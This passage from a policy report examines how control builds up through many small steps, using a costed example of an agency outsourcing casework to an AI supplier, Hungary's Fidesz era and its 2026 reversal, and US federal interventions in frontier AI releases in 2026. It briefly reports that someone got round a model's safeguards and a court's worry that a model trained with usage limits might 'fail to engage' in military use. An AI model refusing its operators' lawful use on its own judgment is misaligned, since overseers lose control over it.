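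Congress tried to make such reviews routine in the same Act, but failed. Under the Act, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on every emergency every six months. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency in two successive periods in 1979 and 1980, but found no public record of another such discussion until 2005 or 2006. Frank Church, who had also co-chaired the original investigation, chaired the committee that held the two early reviews. In practice, Congress treats the six-monthly vote as optional, and the Act has no penalty for missing it.

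The original investigation had its own staff and a specific task, while the routine reviews depended on busy legislators wanting to hold them. One remedy is to block the next step, such as a new contract or power, until the review is done. The actor under review would then have a reason to make sure the review happens. That actor might also try to choose the reviewers or narrow their questions, so someone else should choose the reviewers and set the questions.

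### A burden of proof that rises

Under a rising burden of proof, the first steps need only a plausible case, while later ones need strong evidence that the benefits are real and that people can still reverse course. Unlike a cap, this lets a valuable late step pass while still blocking a trivial one. The drawback is that "strong evidence" is easier to reinterpret than a numerical limit, especially for a decision-maker who already favours the step.

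UK takeover law imposes this kind of burden by presuming that certain connected companies are acting together unless they show otherwise. The Takeover Panel's *RS 2022/2* (2022) revised those presumptions. The companies know more about their relationship than the Panel does, so it makes sense to require the proof from them. An AI supplier that wants its seventh contract is similarly well placed to show how a customer could leave.

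In the US, by contrast, extending an emergency has mostly required no more justification than declaring it. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) points out that President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 and extended it a year later without further explanation. Diamond wants courts to examine emergency actions more closely when a government has a record of dubious ones. After finding that officials had misled them, some judges have already stopped presuming that the government follows the rules and tells courts the truth. These cases show that judges can demand more justification from an actor with a bad record, but not yet that they would do so merely because a lawful sequence had become long.

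### Undoing an old step first

A regulator can also allow a new step on condition that an earlier one is reversed, as Australia's competition authority did in the Petstock case. This suits cases where an early step went unchallenged and now matters more than the new one. It also keeps the cumulative effect steady without permanently ruling out better proposals.

People can satisfy such a rule by giving up something worthless, such as a contract that was about to end anyway. They can also swap an old step for a broader new one. In November 1994 President Clinton declared an emergency over weapons of mass destruction and revoked two earlier declarations on weapons proliferation. Combining the overlapping orders may have been sensible, and the number of emergencies fell. But the new one is still in force, so the change would have counted as progress under a rule based only on the number of declarations.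 A better rule would require people to compare how each step affects control and exit time, and to undo the old step in practice before the new one begins.

### An agency and its AI supplier

Suppose a benefits agency divides part of its casework into ten blocks, each 8% of its total caseload, and hands them one after another to the same AI supplier. Each handover saves £1 million a year. A limit of 10% per step would allow all ten, after which the supplier would handle 80% of the caseload and the agency's exit time would be 14 months.

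To compare the savings with the risk, suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the agency suddenly loses the supplier, perhaps through bankruptcy or a dispute. The supplier's casework then stops until the agency restores it. Each block left undone costs £1 million a month in late payments, emergency staff and compensation. With six blocks and an exit time of 5.5 months, a sudden loss costs £33 million, so the expected cost is 5% of that, or £1.65 million a year. Amounts in the table are in thousands of pounds a year.

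| Blocks handed over | Share of caseload | Exit time in months | Savings | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 25 | 975 |
| 2 | 16% | 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 24% | 1.5 | 3,000 | 225 | 2,775 |
| 4 | 32% | 2.5 | 4,000 | 500 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 40% | 4 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 48% | 5.5 | 6,000 | 1,650 | 4,350 |
| 7 | 56% | 7.5 | 7,000 | 2,625 | 4,375 |
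| 8 | 64% | 9.5 | 8,000 | 3,800 | 4,200 |
| 9 | 72% | 12 | 9,000 | 5,400 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 80% | 14 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |

A 40% cap on the supplier's total share allows five blocks and stops the sixth, which would take the share to 48%. The agency gives up £5 million a year in savings but, once the risk is included, ends up £1 million a year better off than with all ten. A six-month ceiling on exit time allows the sixth block and stops the seventh, which would raise exit time to 7.5 months. With six blocks, the agency gives up £4 million in savings and ends up £1.35 million better off than with all ten, though seven blocks would be very slightly better.

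A careful reviewer could underestimate the risk of the tenth block and approve it. If the supplier fails, that block's casework stops for 14 months, so its expected loss is £700,000 a year, less than the £1 million it saves. But handing it over also raises exit time from 12 months to 14 for the nine blocks already with the supplier. That adds £900,000 a year in expected losses, which no business case includes. The total expected loss is £1.6 million a year, so the agency would lose a net £600,000 a year by approving the block.

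A rising burden of proof, unlike a cap, could have allowed the sixth block if it saved enough. Suppose any step that takes the supplier above 40% must save at least three times the expected loss it adds. The sixth block adds £650,000, so it would have to save at least £1.95 million. A saving of £1 million isn't enough, but £2 million would be.

### When stopping is the wrong call

The 5% chance of losing the supplier is the least certain number in the example, and it can change the verdict. The next table gives the net benefit in millions of pounds a year for three levels of risk. Its last column covers the option where the agency hands over all ten blocks but spends £2 million a year on trained staff, copies of its data and a standby system, so that exit never takes more than four months.

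| Yearly chance of losing the supplier | All ten blocks | 40% cap (five) | Six-month ceiling (six) | All ten, with a standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.60 | 4.80 | 5.67 | 7.60 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.35 | 6.00 |
| 10% | −4.00 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 4.00 |

If the yearly risk is 1%, both limits are mistakes. Stopping after six blocks makes the agency almost £3 million a year worse off than handing over all ten, and even the standby costs more than it is worth. Handing over all ten without a standby is better than stopping at six as long as the yearly risk is below about 3.7%. At 5% and 10%, handing over all ten with a standby is better than either limit. The agency should therefore ask what would make the next step safe before refusing it. An exit test should confirm that four months is realistic, because the advantage disappears if the standby would not work in practice.

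The agency can't base the 5% on the supplier's record alone, because a supplier that behaved well with one block may not do so with ten. The chance of trouble may rise with each block, which would strengthen the case for stopping early. The calculation also leaves out anything that is hard to value in money, such as whether ministers could still change how the system decides claims. If losing that control would be permanent, a modest financial benefit isn't a good reason to continue.

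False alarms matter more when a rule applies to many organisations. Suppose 100 agencies each have six blocks with a supplier, and in ten of them the supplier would exploit its position. A review flags nine of those ten and 18 of the other 90, so two-thirds of its alarms are false. If each alarm delays the remaining four blocks for a year, the 27 agencies lose £108 million in savings. To offset that loss, the nine correct alarms have to prevent more than £12 million of harm each. If the agencies can settle each case in three months, the loss falls to £27 million and each correct alarm has to prevent more than £3 million of harm.

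An alarm that leads to a short pause can therefore be quite sensitive, while one that leads to cancellation needs much better evidence. A false alarm may also hurt people waiting for benefits, if the AI system would have processed their claims faster. If most alarms are false, officials will probably start to ignore them, including the real ones.

### Fairness to the last proposer

Suppose the first five blocks were routine address changes and reminders, and the sixth is disability claims, where people wait months for a decision. The disability team's request is the same size as each of the others, and the cap rules it out only because it came sixth. If it had come first, it would have been accepted, and the address changes might have exceeded the cap instead.

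The later blocks add more risk only because they come later. The tenth adds £1.6 million a year in expected losses and the first only £25,000. If the blocks are alike and each team is equally responsible for the £7 million total, each team's share is £700,000. Making the last team answer for the whole increase lets the earlier teams keep their savings while somebody else pays for the risk they helped to create.

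Refusal is easier to justify when one actor took all the steps and knew the limit. A company that has made fourteen acquisitions has little basis for objecting that the fifteenth is no bigger than the others. Refusal is harder to justify when different actors proposed the steps, when nobody announced the limit in advance, or when others pushed the proposer over it. UK takeover law deals with a version of the last problem, in which a shareholder's percentage of the votes rises because other shares lose theirs. The Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2025/1* (2025) provides for exemptions from the requirement to make an offer, which companies disclose when they join the market. A shareholder can't use the exemption as cover for a build-up, because it normally ends if the shareholder or an ally buys more shares before the voting rights change, unless the purchase would not have required an offer anyway.

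The agency has several fairer options than refusing whichever team comes last:

- It can reopen the whole allocation and give the five places under the cap to the blocks that benefit most. If handing over disability claims saves £1.8 million and address changes only £400,000, swapping them gains £1.4 million a year before the expense of the move.
- It can charge every block for the risk they create together. The standby would take £200,000 a year from each of ten teams, instead of £2 million from the team that happened to make it necessary.
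- It can give the disability team another supplier, provided that supplier doesn't depend on the same underlying AI system.
- If a refusal really can't wait, it can make the refusal temporary, set a date for reviewing all the blocks and give the disability team extra staff until then.

Reopening old decisions can be unfair too. The address team may have retrained its staff and signed a contract in good faith, and taking its block back could harm people who had no part in the original choice. An agency can reduce that problem by telling every team from the start that its place is temporary and may go to a later proposal. Without such a warning, it may be fairer to let the address team finish its contract and reserve the next free place for disability claims.

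## Hungary, 2010 to 2026: a long sequence and its reversal

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote in Hungary's parliamentary election. Under the electoral system this gave it 67% of the seats, enough to change any part of the constitution with a single two-thirds vote. Fidesz spent the next sixteen years tightening its hold on the state. In April 2026 another party won a two-thirds majority and began to undo the changes. We can therefore compare what an assessor would have concluded during those years with what happened.

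### The main steps

A written rule for choosing the steps might be "every change since 2010 in who controls the courts, elections, news media or law-making, or in what it would take to reverse that control". The rule would include these steps, among others.

| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | Twelve amendments to the old constitution | Fidesz gained control over the choice of constitutional judges, and halved the number of seats in parliament, so every electoral district had to change |
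| April 2011 | A new constitution, the Fundamental Law | Dozens of "cardinal laws" followed, which only a two-thirds vote could change |
| 2011 | Retirement at 62 for judges | Senior judges had to leave |
| March 2013 | Fourth Amendment to the new constitution | Most of the rules that the Constitutional Court had annulled in December 2012 came back |
| November 2018 | Merger of pro-government media | Owners gave more than 400 outlets to one foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review |
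| From 2020 | Emergency powers | Government decrees could override acts of parliament |

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele has followed the sequence since it began. In *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, she describes an early amendment that clearly enabled a later step. The old constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a new one. Fidesz had too few seats for that, but its two-thirds majority was enough to delete the requirement. The opposition could then no longer block a new constitution, and Fidesz passed one with only its own votes.

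There is also evidence of a plan. In 2009 Orbán told supporters that seizing and holding power required money, ideology and votes, according to Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026). Voters in 2010 did not approve such a plan, because Fidesz did not mention constitutional reform during the campaign.

The sequence began fairly abruptly. One party replaced the whole constitution within a year of first amending it. A reviewer could have objected to that step alone, and many did. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) regretted that Hungary had adopted the constitution and cardinal laws in a "hasty and opaque manner".

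Later steps fit the pattern of gradual capture better. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, reports that the government justified its decree powers first with the pandemic and later with the war in Ukraine. Many decrees had nothing to do with either, and some of their provisions were later written into ordinary law.

### The defence that such rules exist elsewhere

The Hungarian government replied to its critics that the EU treaties commit members to democracy and the rule of law but do not prescribe particular institutions. It asked how Britain could have a sovereign parliament if "correctly functioning checks and balances" were a common European requirement. These replies appear in Tavares (2013), *Draft report on the situation of fundamental rights*, a European Parliament document.

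Its experts could also name a respectable democracy that used almost any rule in the new constitution. Several EU countries have a single-chamber parliament. German law lets the size of electoral districts vary by up to 25%, the same limit as Hungary's new map. Defenders of the Fourth Amendment pointed out that France, too, had changed its constitution after its constitutional court rejected gender quotas. These are fair points, and anyone who condemns a Hungarian rule should be able to explain why the same rule is acceptable in another democracy.

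Scheppele replied, first in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), that the combination of rules matters. A "Frankenstate" is made of reasonable rules that interact badly, much as Frankenstein's monster was made of parts from normal bodies. In Germany, uneven districts do little harm because seats from party lists restore the balance between votes and seats. Hungary combined uneven districts with a bonus for the winner, copied from Italy, and got one of the least proportional systems in Europe.

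The new constitution also contained what Scheppele calls a trap for any other party that won an election:

1. A three-member Budget Council could veto any budget that added to the national debt, as almost any budget would.
2. Fidesz and its allies chose the members, for terms of six or twelve years, and replacing them required a two-thirds vote.
3. If parliament had no budget by 31 March, the president, also a Fidesz choice, could dissolve it and call an election.
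4. The council and president could repeat this every year until voters returned a government that Fidesz accepted.

A reviewer could approve a debt limit, long terms for independent officials and a budget deadline without noticing that together they form a trap. Scheppele acknowledges that Fidesz may have created it by accident. It was never tested, because no other party governed until 2026.

A hostile reader can also abuse the argument. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, so in any constitution such a reader will probably find two rules that could together produce a bad outcome. The budget trap is a stronger example than most because Scheppele specified who could use it, against whom, and by what steps.

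European reviewers were poorly placed to find such combinations. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutions, sent separate teams to assess the laws on the media, courts, elections, churches and prosecutors. Scheppele considers each team's work excellent, but their mandates limited them to one law at a time. The team that assessed the constitution as a whole was not responsible for assessing how it worked with the other laws.

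### How the EU responded

The European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking a particular EU law. It took Hungary to the court over the judges' retirement age, and in November 2012 the court ruled that Hungary had discriminated by age. The ruling was a success, but it did not settle who should control the courts, because the case was about discrimination.

*The Rule of Law Writ Large* (Scheppele, 2025) lists major steps that the Commission never brought before the court. They include the capture of the media authority, the prosecutor's office and the election office, and the years of rule by decree.

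Scheppele had proposed a *systemic infringement action*, in which the Commission would combine related breaches in one case. For example, it could have combined the retirement of judges with changes in how courts chose and disciplined them, and asked for a ruling on judicial independence. The Court of Justice could then have ordered a remedy for the whole pattern. But if the Commission had lost, the court would have seemed to approve the whole pattern. The government would also have argued, as it did in 2013, that the EU had no authority over the structure of Hungary's constitution.

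Withholding funds gave the EU a broader tool. Rules that took effect in 2021 allow it to do so over corruption, weak courts or breaches of fundamental rights. Faced with large cuts, Hungary promised a long list of anti-corruption measures, as Verfassungsblog (2022) reported, but it refused to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud involving EU money. By 2026 the EU was withholding more than €16 billion. One set of conditions could cover several institutions without a separate judgment on each law, but the freeze began about twelve years after the first steps.

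The Council of Europe was slow too. A committee of its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) recommended formal monitoring of Hungary in April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Wrong Direction on Rights*. PACE began monitoring in October 2022.

### What an assessor could have concluded at the time

The table gives Hungary's scores in the *Nations in Transit* reports by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates democracies. The scores are on the reports' current scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is best. Each edition covers the previous year.

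| Edition | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.61 | Consolidated democracy |
| 2014 | 5.04 | Consolidated democracy |
| 2015 | 4.82 | Semi-consolidated democracy |
| 2020 | 3.96 | Hybrid regime |

Anyone who waited for the category to change would have reacted in 2015, after almost half the fall between the 2010 and 2020 editions had happened. These are expert judgments, with the weaknesses that Little and Meng describe, so it helps to compare them with the legal changes and election results.

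In 2011, a per-step reviewer would have approved most of the new constitution's provisions. An assessor who compared the ruling party's control with the 2010 baseline would have found a large increase, because the party could now choose the constitutional judges and had rewritten the constitution alone. But calling this capture would have been premature, because the opposition could still win an election, and in 2012 both the Constitutional Court and the EU's court ruled against the government. The assessor could sensibly have recommended requiring votes from another party for further constitutional changes.

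Jakab and Sonnevend (2013), in *Continuity with Deficiencies*, also examined the whole constitution but were less alarmed than Scheppele. They saw much continuity with the earlier democratic constitution, but warned of a constitutional crisis whenever a government lacked the majority to amend the new one. Without that majority, a new government could win office and still be unable to change much.

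**In 2014**, the evidence that the early steps were protecting Fidesz became much stronger. Its share of the vote fell to 45% in the first election under the new rules, yet it won 133 of 199 seats, exactly the number needed for a two-thirds majority. A divided opposition also contributed to this result. The Fourth Amendment had already shown that the government could respond to a defeat in the Constitutional Court by changing the constitution. By then, an assessor should have treated the steps as self-reinforcing and asked for changes to the electoral law before the next election.

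By 2020, the scores, the media merger and the decree powers all suggested gradual capture. A reviewer judging each step separately could still have approved the emergency law, since many democracies adopted one during the pandemic. But viewed as part of the sequence since 2010, the law gave more power to a government that already faced unusually weak courts and media. An assessor would have been right to recommend that the law expire soon unless renewed by someone other than the government's own majority. The assessor's likely mistake at this point would have been to conclude that the government could no longer lose an election.

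### The election of April 2026

Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, built up the centre-right Tisza party in about two years. On 12 April 2026 it won 141 of the 199 seats (El País, *El monumental desafío de Péter Magyar para desmantelar la Hungría capturada*). Turnout was 79%, up from 69.6% in 2022. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that the result was almost a mirror image of the previous one.

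| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 67% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 71% |

The winner's bonus, which had protected Fidesz as long as it came first, gave its opponents the power to rewrite everything when it came second. The Irish Times reported that Orbán conceded immediately, though few Hungarians had expected him to give up power without a fight. The newspaper attributed the result to public anger over living standards, public services and corruption.

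Scheppele's *The Rule of Law Writ Large*, published fifteen months earlier, wrongly predicted that Fidesz would "almost surely never allow itself to lose an election". The forecast had some basis, since a united opposition had lost badly in 2022. But it treated a large advantage as a near guarantee, and the evidence from 2014 and 2022 could not show how the system would respond to a much more popular challenger.

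The warnings about entrenchment were more accurate than the forecast about elections. Tisza needed 133 seats for a two-thirds majority. With nine fewer seats, it would have governed under cardinal laws it couldn't change, alongside officials it couldn't replace and a Budget Council that could veto its budgets. Poland's new government had already faced a similar problem, because a hostile president could block its judicial reforms. Hungary's reversal therefore depended on Tisza winning two-thirds of the seats, and a slightly smaller victory might have changed little.

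By this report's definitions, Fidesz had captured some functions, such as public broadcasting, but not the country as a whole, because voters could still remove it. An assessor should judge each function separately, and should distinguish a government that is hard to defeat from one whose defeat would change little. A reversal also does not undo the harm already done. The economist István János Tóth estimates that corruption on contracts awarded between 2011 and 2023 may have cost EU taxpayers between €3.2 billion and €5.5 billion.

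Recoveries like Hungary's are fairly common. *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) counts 102 cases between 1900 and 2023 in which a move towards autocracy was closely followed by a linked move towards democracy. These "U-turns" make up 52% of all moves towards autocracy, and 73% of those in the last thirty years. In about 90% of U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or rose above it.

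These rates are compatible with the finding that 77% of sustained declines in democracies ended in breakdown, because a country can break down and then recover. They also include autocracies that became harsher for a time, so they don't measure how likely an elected government's slow build-up of power is to be reversed. They are a good reason to doubt any claim that a decline is permanent, but they don't justify waiting for it to correct itself.

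### The same test for the new government

Magyar's government quickly took news programmes on public television and radio off the air pending an overhaul, and replaced Orbán-era appointees at state companies and regulators. In June it published a seventeenth amendment to the constitution and allowed five days for public comment. Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. President Tamás Sulyok, whom the previous parliament had elected in 2024, signed it and stepped down (The Irish Times, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

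The same rule for choosing steps has to apply to both Fidesz and Tisza. The table includes an earlier amendment from June, which limited prime ministers to eight years in office.

| Change | Effect on Tisza's control now | Effect on a later challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the president's term | Removes an opponent who could delay laws | Small, since the next president serves at most five years |
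| Constitutional judges retire at 70 | Opens 4 of the court's 15 seats | May face more judges chosen by Tisza |
| Members of parliament limited to 12 years | Little, since Tisza is a new party | Excludes Orbán and other experienced opponents |
| Prime ministers limited to 8 years | Magyar can serve only one more term | Excludes Orbán, but also forces Tisza to change leaders |
| Fewer laws need a two-thirds vote | Little, since Tisza has two-thirds | Can reverse more with a simple majority |
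| Ends the budget veto | Removes a check | Removes the trap that Scheppele described |

The changes to who holds office mostly help Tisza, but several of the changes to the rules would make it easier for another party to govern. Fidesz made this harder in 2010 and 2011 by extending its appointees' terms and putting more laws beyond the reach of a simple majority. A count of constitutional amendments would not show this difference.

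The procedures were much more alike. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that the government has a mandate to repair the damage, but objects that it changed the constitution to remove the president instead of using the existing impeachment process. The report also compares the new age limit with the one that Fidesz used against judges in 2011. That comparison depends partly on the baseline. Compared with the rules in June 2026, the limit forces out sitting judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt, but compared with those in 2012, it restores a rule that Fidesz abolished in 2013 to keep five judges it preferred. Even so, restoring the rule doesn't require applying it to sitting judges.

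Other critics include Amnesty International, which argued that Sulyok had a right to a fair procedure, and Fidesz, which accused Tisza of creating an autocracy. The amendment's defenders include András Baka, a former head of the Supreme Court whose own term ended early under Orbán. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that Baka considers it justified if it opens the way to a new constitutional order. Zsuzsanna Szelényi, who wrote the *Social Europe* article, sees a conflict among acting fast enough to prevent a populist comeback, governing democratically and strictly obeying constitutional rules.

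The case for speed is strong where officials could have blocked reform or the EU's deadlines were close. About €10 billion of the frozen money was due to expire in August 2026. The case is weaker for the twelve-year limit on members of parliament, which applies only from the next election and could have waited for a proper consultation. The political scientist Daniel Hegedüs told *The Irish Times* that little limits Magyar except public opinion, his own popularity and perhaps the EU. An assessor should therefore ask for commitments that would still hold if Magyar became less restrained.

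A new electoral law would be one. Tisza plans a more proportional system that would reduce the risk of one party winning a constitutional majority, according to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). That would remove the seat bonus that gave Tisza its power. The critics will have a much better case if the bonus remains at the 2030 election or new rules favour Tisza in some other way.

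The other is a new constitution, for which the government began consultations in December 2026. Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* (2026) describes a proposed 40-member advisory council. The governing party would appoint 10 of the members, but the government would write the text itself. Magyar also wants to stop every new two-thirds majority from amending the constitution. That limit would protect all the parties if several of them agree to the text first, but if only Tisza does, it would entrench one party's choices, much as the cardinal laws did.

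A planned referendum on the constitution could give other parties some influence. Under the current rules, it is valid only if at least half of eligible voters, just over 4 million people, cast valid votes. Tisza won about 3.3 million votes in April, so a boycott by its opponents could defeat the constitution, as Magyar Nemzet's *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026) points out. The government can reduce that risk by winning support from outside its party. It could also use its two-thirds majority to lower the turnout requirement, which an assessor should count as a new step towards control.

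## Government control of frontier AI in the United States in 2026

Most US federal measures on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have come since March 2026. Their outcome is unknown, whereas we know at least part of the outcome of Hungary's sixteen-year sequence. President Trump took office in January 2025 promising to keep the government out of the AI industry's way, and repealed the Biden administration's order on AI safety the same day. By autumn 2026 the government had forced one company to withdraw two models, asked another company to hold back one, and finished a testing framework that it refused to publish.

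### The steps so far

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws | The company's limits on use could make military systems fail |
| 2 June | An executive order sets up voluntary government access to models before release | Models with hacking abilities create security risks |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models | Someone had found a way round one model's safeguards |
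| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | OpenAI cited the government's request |
| August | Officials finish the testing framework but don't publish it | None in public |
| 4 October | Trump announces a task force, the Super Intelligence Force | Keeping the American lead and protecting the public |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its own AI task force | Coordinating enforcement against misuse |

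The dispute with Anthropic began over military use of its Claude models. According to the company's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 and six months later demanded access to it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's supply chain label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

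Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August a California judge ruled that one was invalid and unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. The court reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds in safety limits. Anthropic asked for a rehearing,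 which the government opposed on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The June executive order was weaker than its first draft, which Trump withdrew on 21 May, reportedly because it might hold back American companies competing with Chinese ones. The draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The signed text, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), allows the government up to 30 days of access before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

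Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its public model, Fable 5, and a restricted version, Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after nineteen days.

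Next, on 26 June, OpenAI complied with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long ...", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government cleared a broad launch twelve days later.

The newest steps are looser. In late September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). They promised internal checks, outside audits and board reviews. After meeting officials in early December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

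### Competing explanations

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at a Democratic-leaning think tank, considers the framework a licensing system. His article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, lists what outsiders still can't find out about it, including which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fuller argument. No single step requires a licence, but officials now set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public gets it. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic will treat officials' requests as orders.

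The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political right, and its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. A forecast deserves more weight than a pattern found afterwards, but this one was only partly correct, because the government shut down Fable 5 under export law rather than through the new review process.

The policy writer Anton Leicht doesn't think anyone planned this. In *Locked Down*, he describes the moves as innocuous decisions and hurried reactions that "often get half-reverted. But something usually sticks". He argues that governments will not leave dangerous technology outside their control, and that AI is easier to control than the printing press was because it depends on a few large data centres and on investors. The government also needs the leading companies to maintain its strategic position,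 and the companies need the government's goodwill. Leicht thinks this arrangement could last, since the state could use advanced AI to police everyone else's AI. In the terms used earlier, he describes drift and predicts lock-in.

The government justifies its actions on security grounds. A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. The best argument for acting early is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). On military use, the acting attorney general argued that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk, *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*).

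This case is compatible with the first two explanations, since every measure could have been justified and control could still have built up. Justification for every measure would count against a charge of bad faith, but an assessor can't check for it because the evidence about Fable 5 is secret or disputed. Anthropic says officials described a narrow weakness that other public models share. David Sacks, a White House adviser, says the company refused to fix it. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, points out that no public evidence shows which account is true.

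Others see no direction. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes "ad hoc and wild swings", and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reads the June order as a sign that the administration still has little desire to regulate. Transformer's opinion piece *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treats the shutdown as part of the government's ongoing feud with one company.

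Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon probably explains some of the events, but it doesn't explain the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from that delay that the government wasn't singling out Anthropic.

### Which steps belong together

A suitable written rule is "every federal decision since January 2025 that changed who decides when, and to whom, an American developer may release a frontier model". It covers the executive order, the export controls, the GPT-5.6 request and the framework. It also covers the withdrawn draft and the repeal of Biden's order, which moved away from government control.

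The rule also detects a step that received less attention. In June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian unit that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials saw this as the national cyber director trying to gain more influence over testing.

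The supply-chain designation doesn't meet the rule, because it concerns the terms on which the military buys AI and left Anthropic free to sell Claude to the public. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), an article for business readers, nevertheless treats the designation and the release controls as one shift. They may be linked, because a company that lost Pentagon business for refusing one demand might give in to the next. But an assessor should test that causal claim instead of assuming it when compiling the list.

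Trump announced in November that the financial regulator would make companies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). This has the same actor and subject as the steps in the sequence, but it doesn't belong there because it would give nobody more say over a release. The Justice Department's task force is a borderline case. Its job is to coordinate investigations and advise on prosecutions (Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). It would belong only if prosecutors used that role to put pressure on releases.

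### The baseline

| Baseline | Situation then | Change in federal control over releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, under Biden's order | Two main sets of rules for AI and cloud companies, and voluntary testing agreements | Up |
| Late January 2025 | Voluntary testing agreements only | Up by more |
| 13 June 2026 | Two leading models offline | Down |
| Likely course without these steps | Probably some new review of models that can hack | Unclear |
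| The order's own promise | No mandatory licensing | Disputed |

The June baseline is not useful for judging the sequence because it starts just after the largest intervention. The first two baselines show the same direction of change. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) helps correct accounts that overlook earlier arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal agency access to major models before release, and the June order broadly continues the reliance on voluntary testing. The new elements are the shutdown, the delay and the leading role of security agencies.

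The hardest comparison is with what would probably have happened without these steps. Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software, and any government would have wanted to examine it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But that administration might have published its criteria or gone to Congress, so this comparison justifies some of the control but not necessarily the secrecy.

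### What has shifted, and what the government gave back

The government has affected two releases so far, one for nineteen days and one for twelve, and two cases are far too few for any statistical test of direction. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the companies nor the government have to disclose that a review took place, so an assessor can't work out what share of new models officials review. The clearest change is that judgment has moved from a civilian unit that published its findings to the NSA's director, who sets a classified threshold.

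| Measure | Undone | Still in place |
|---|---|---|
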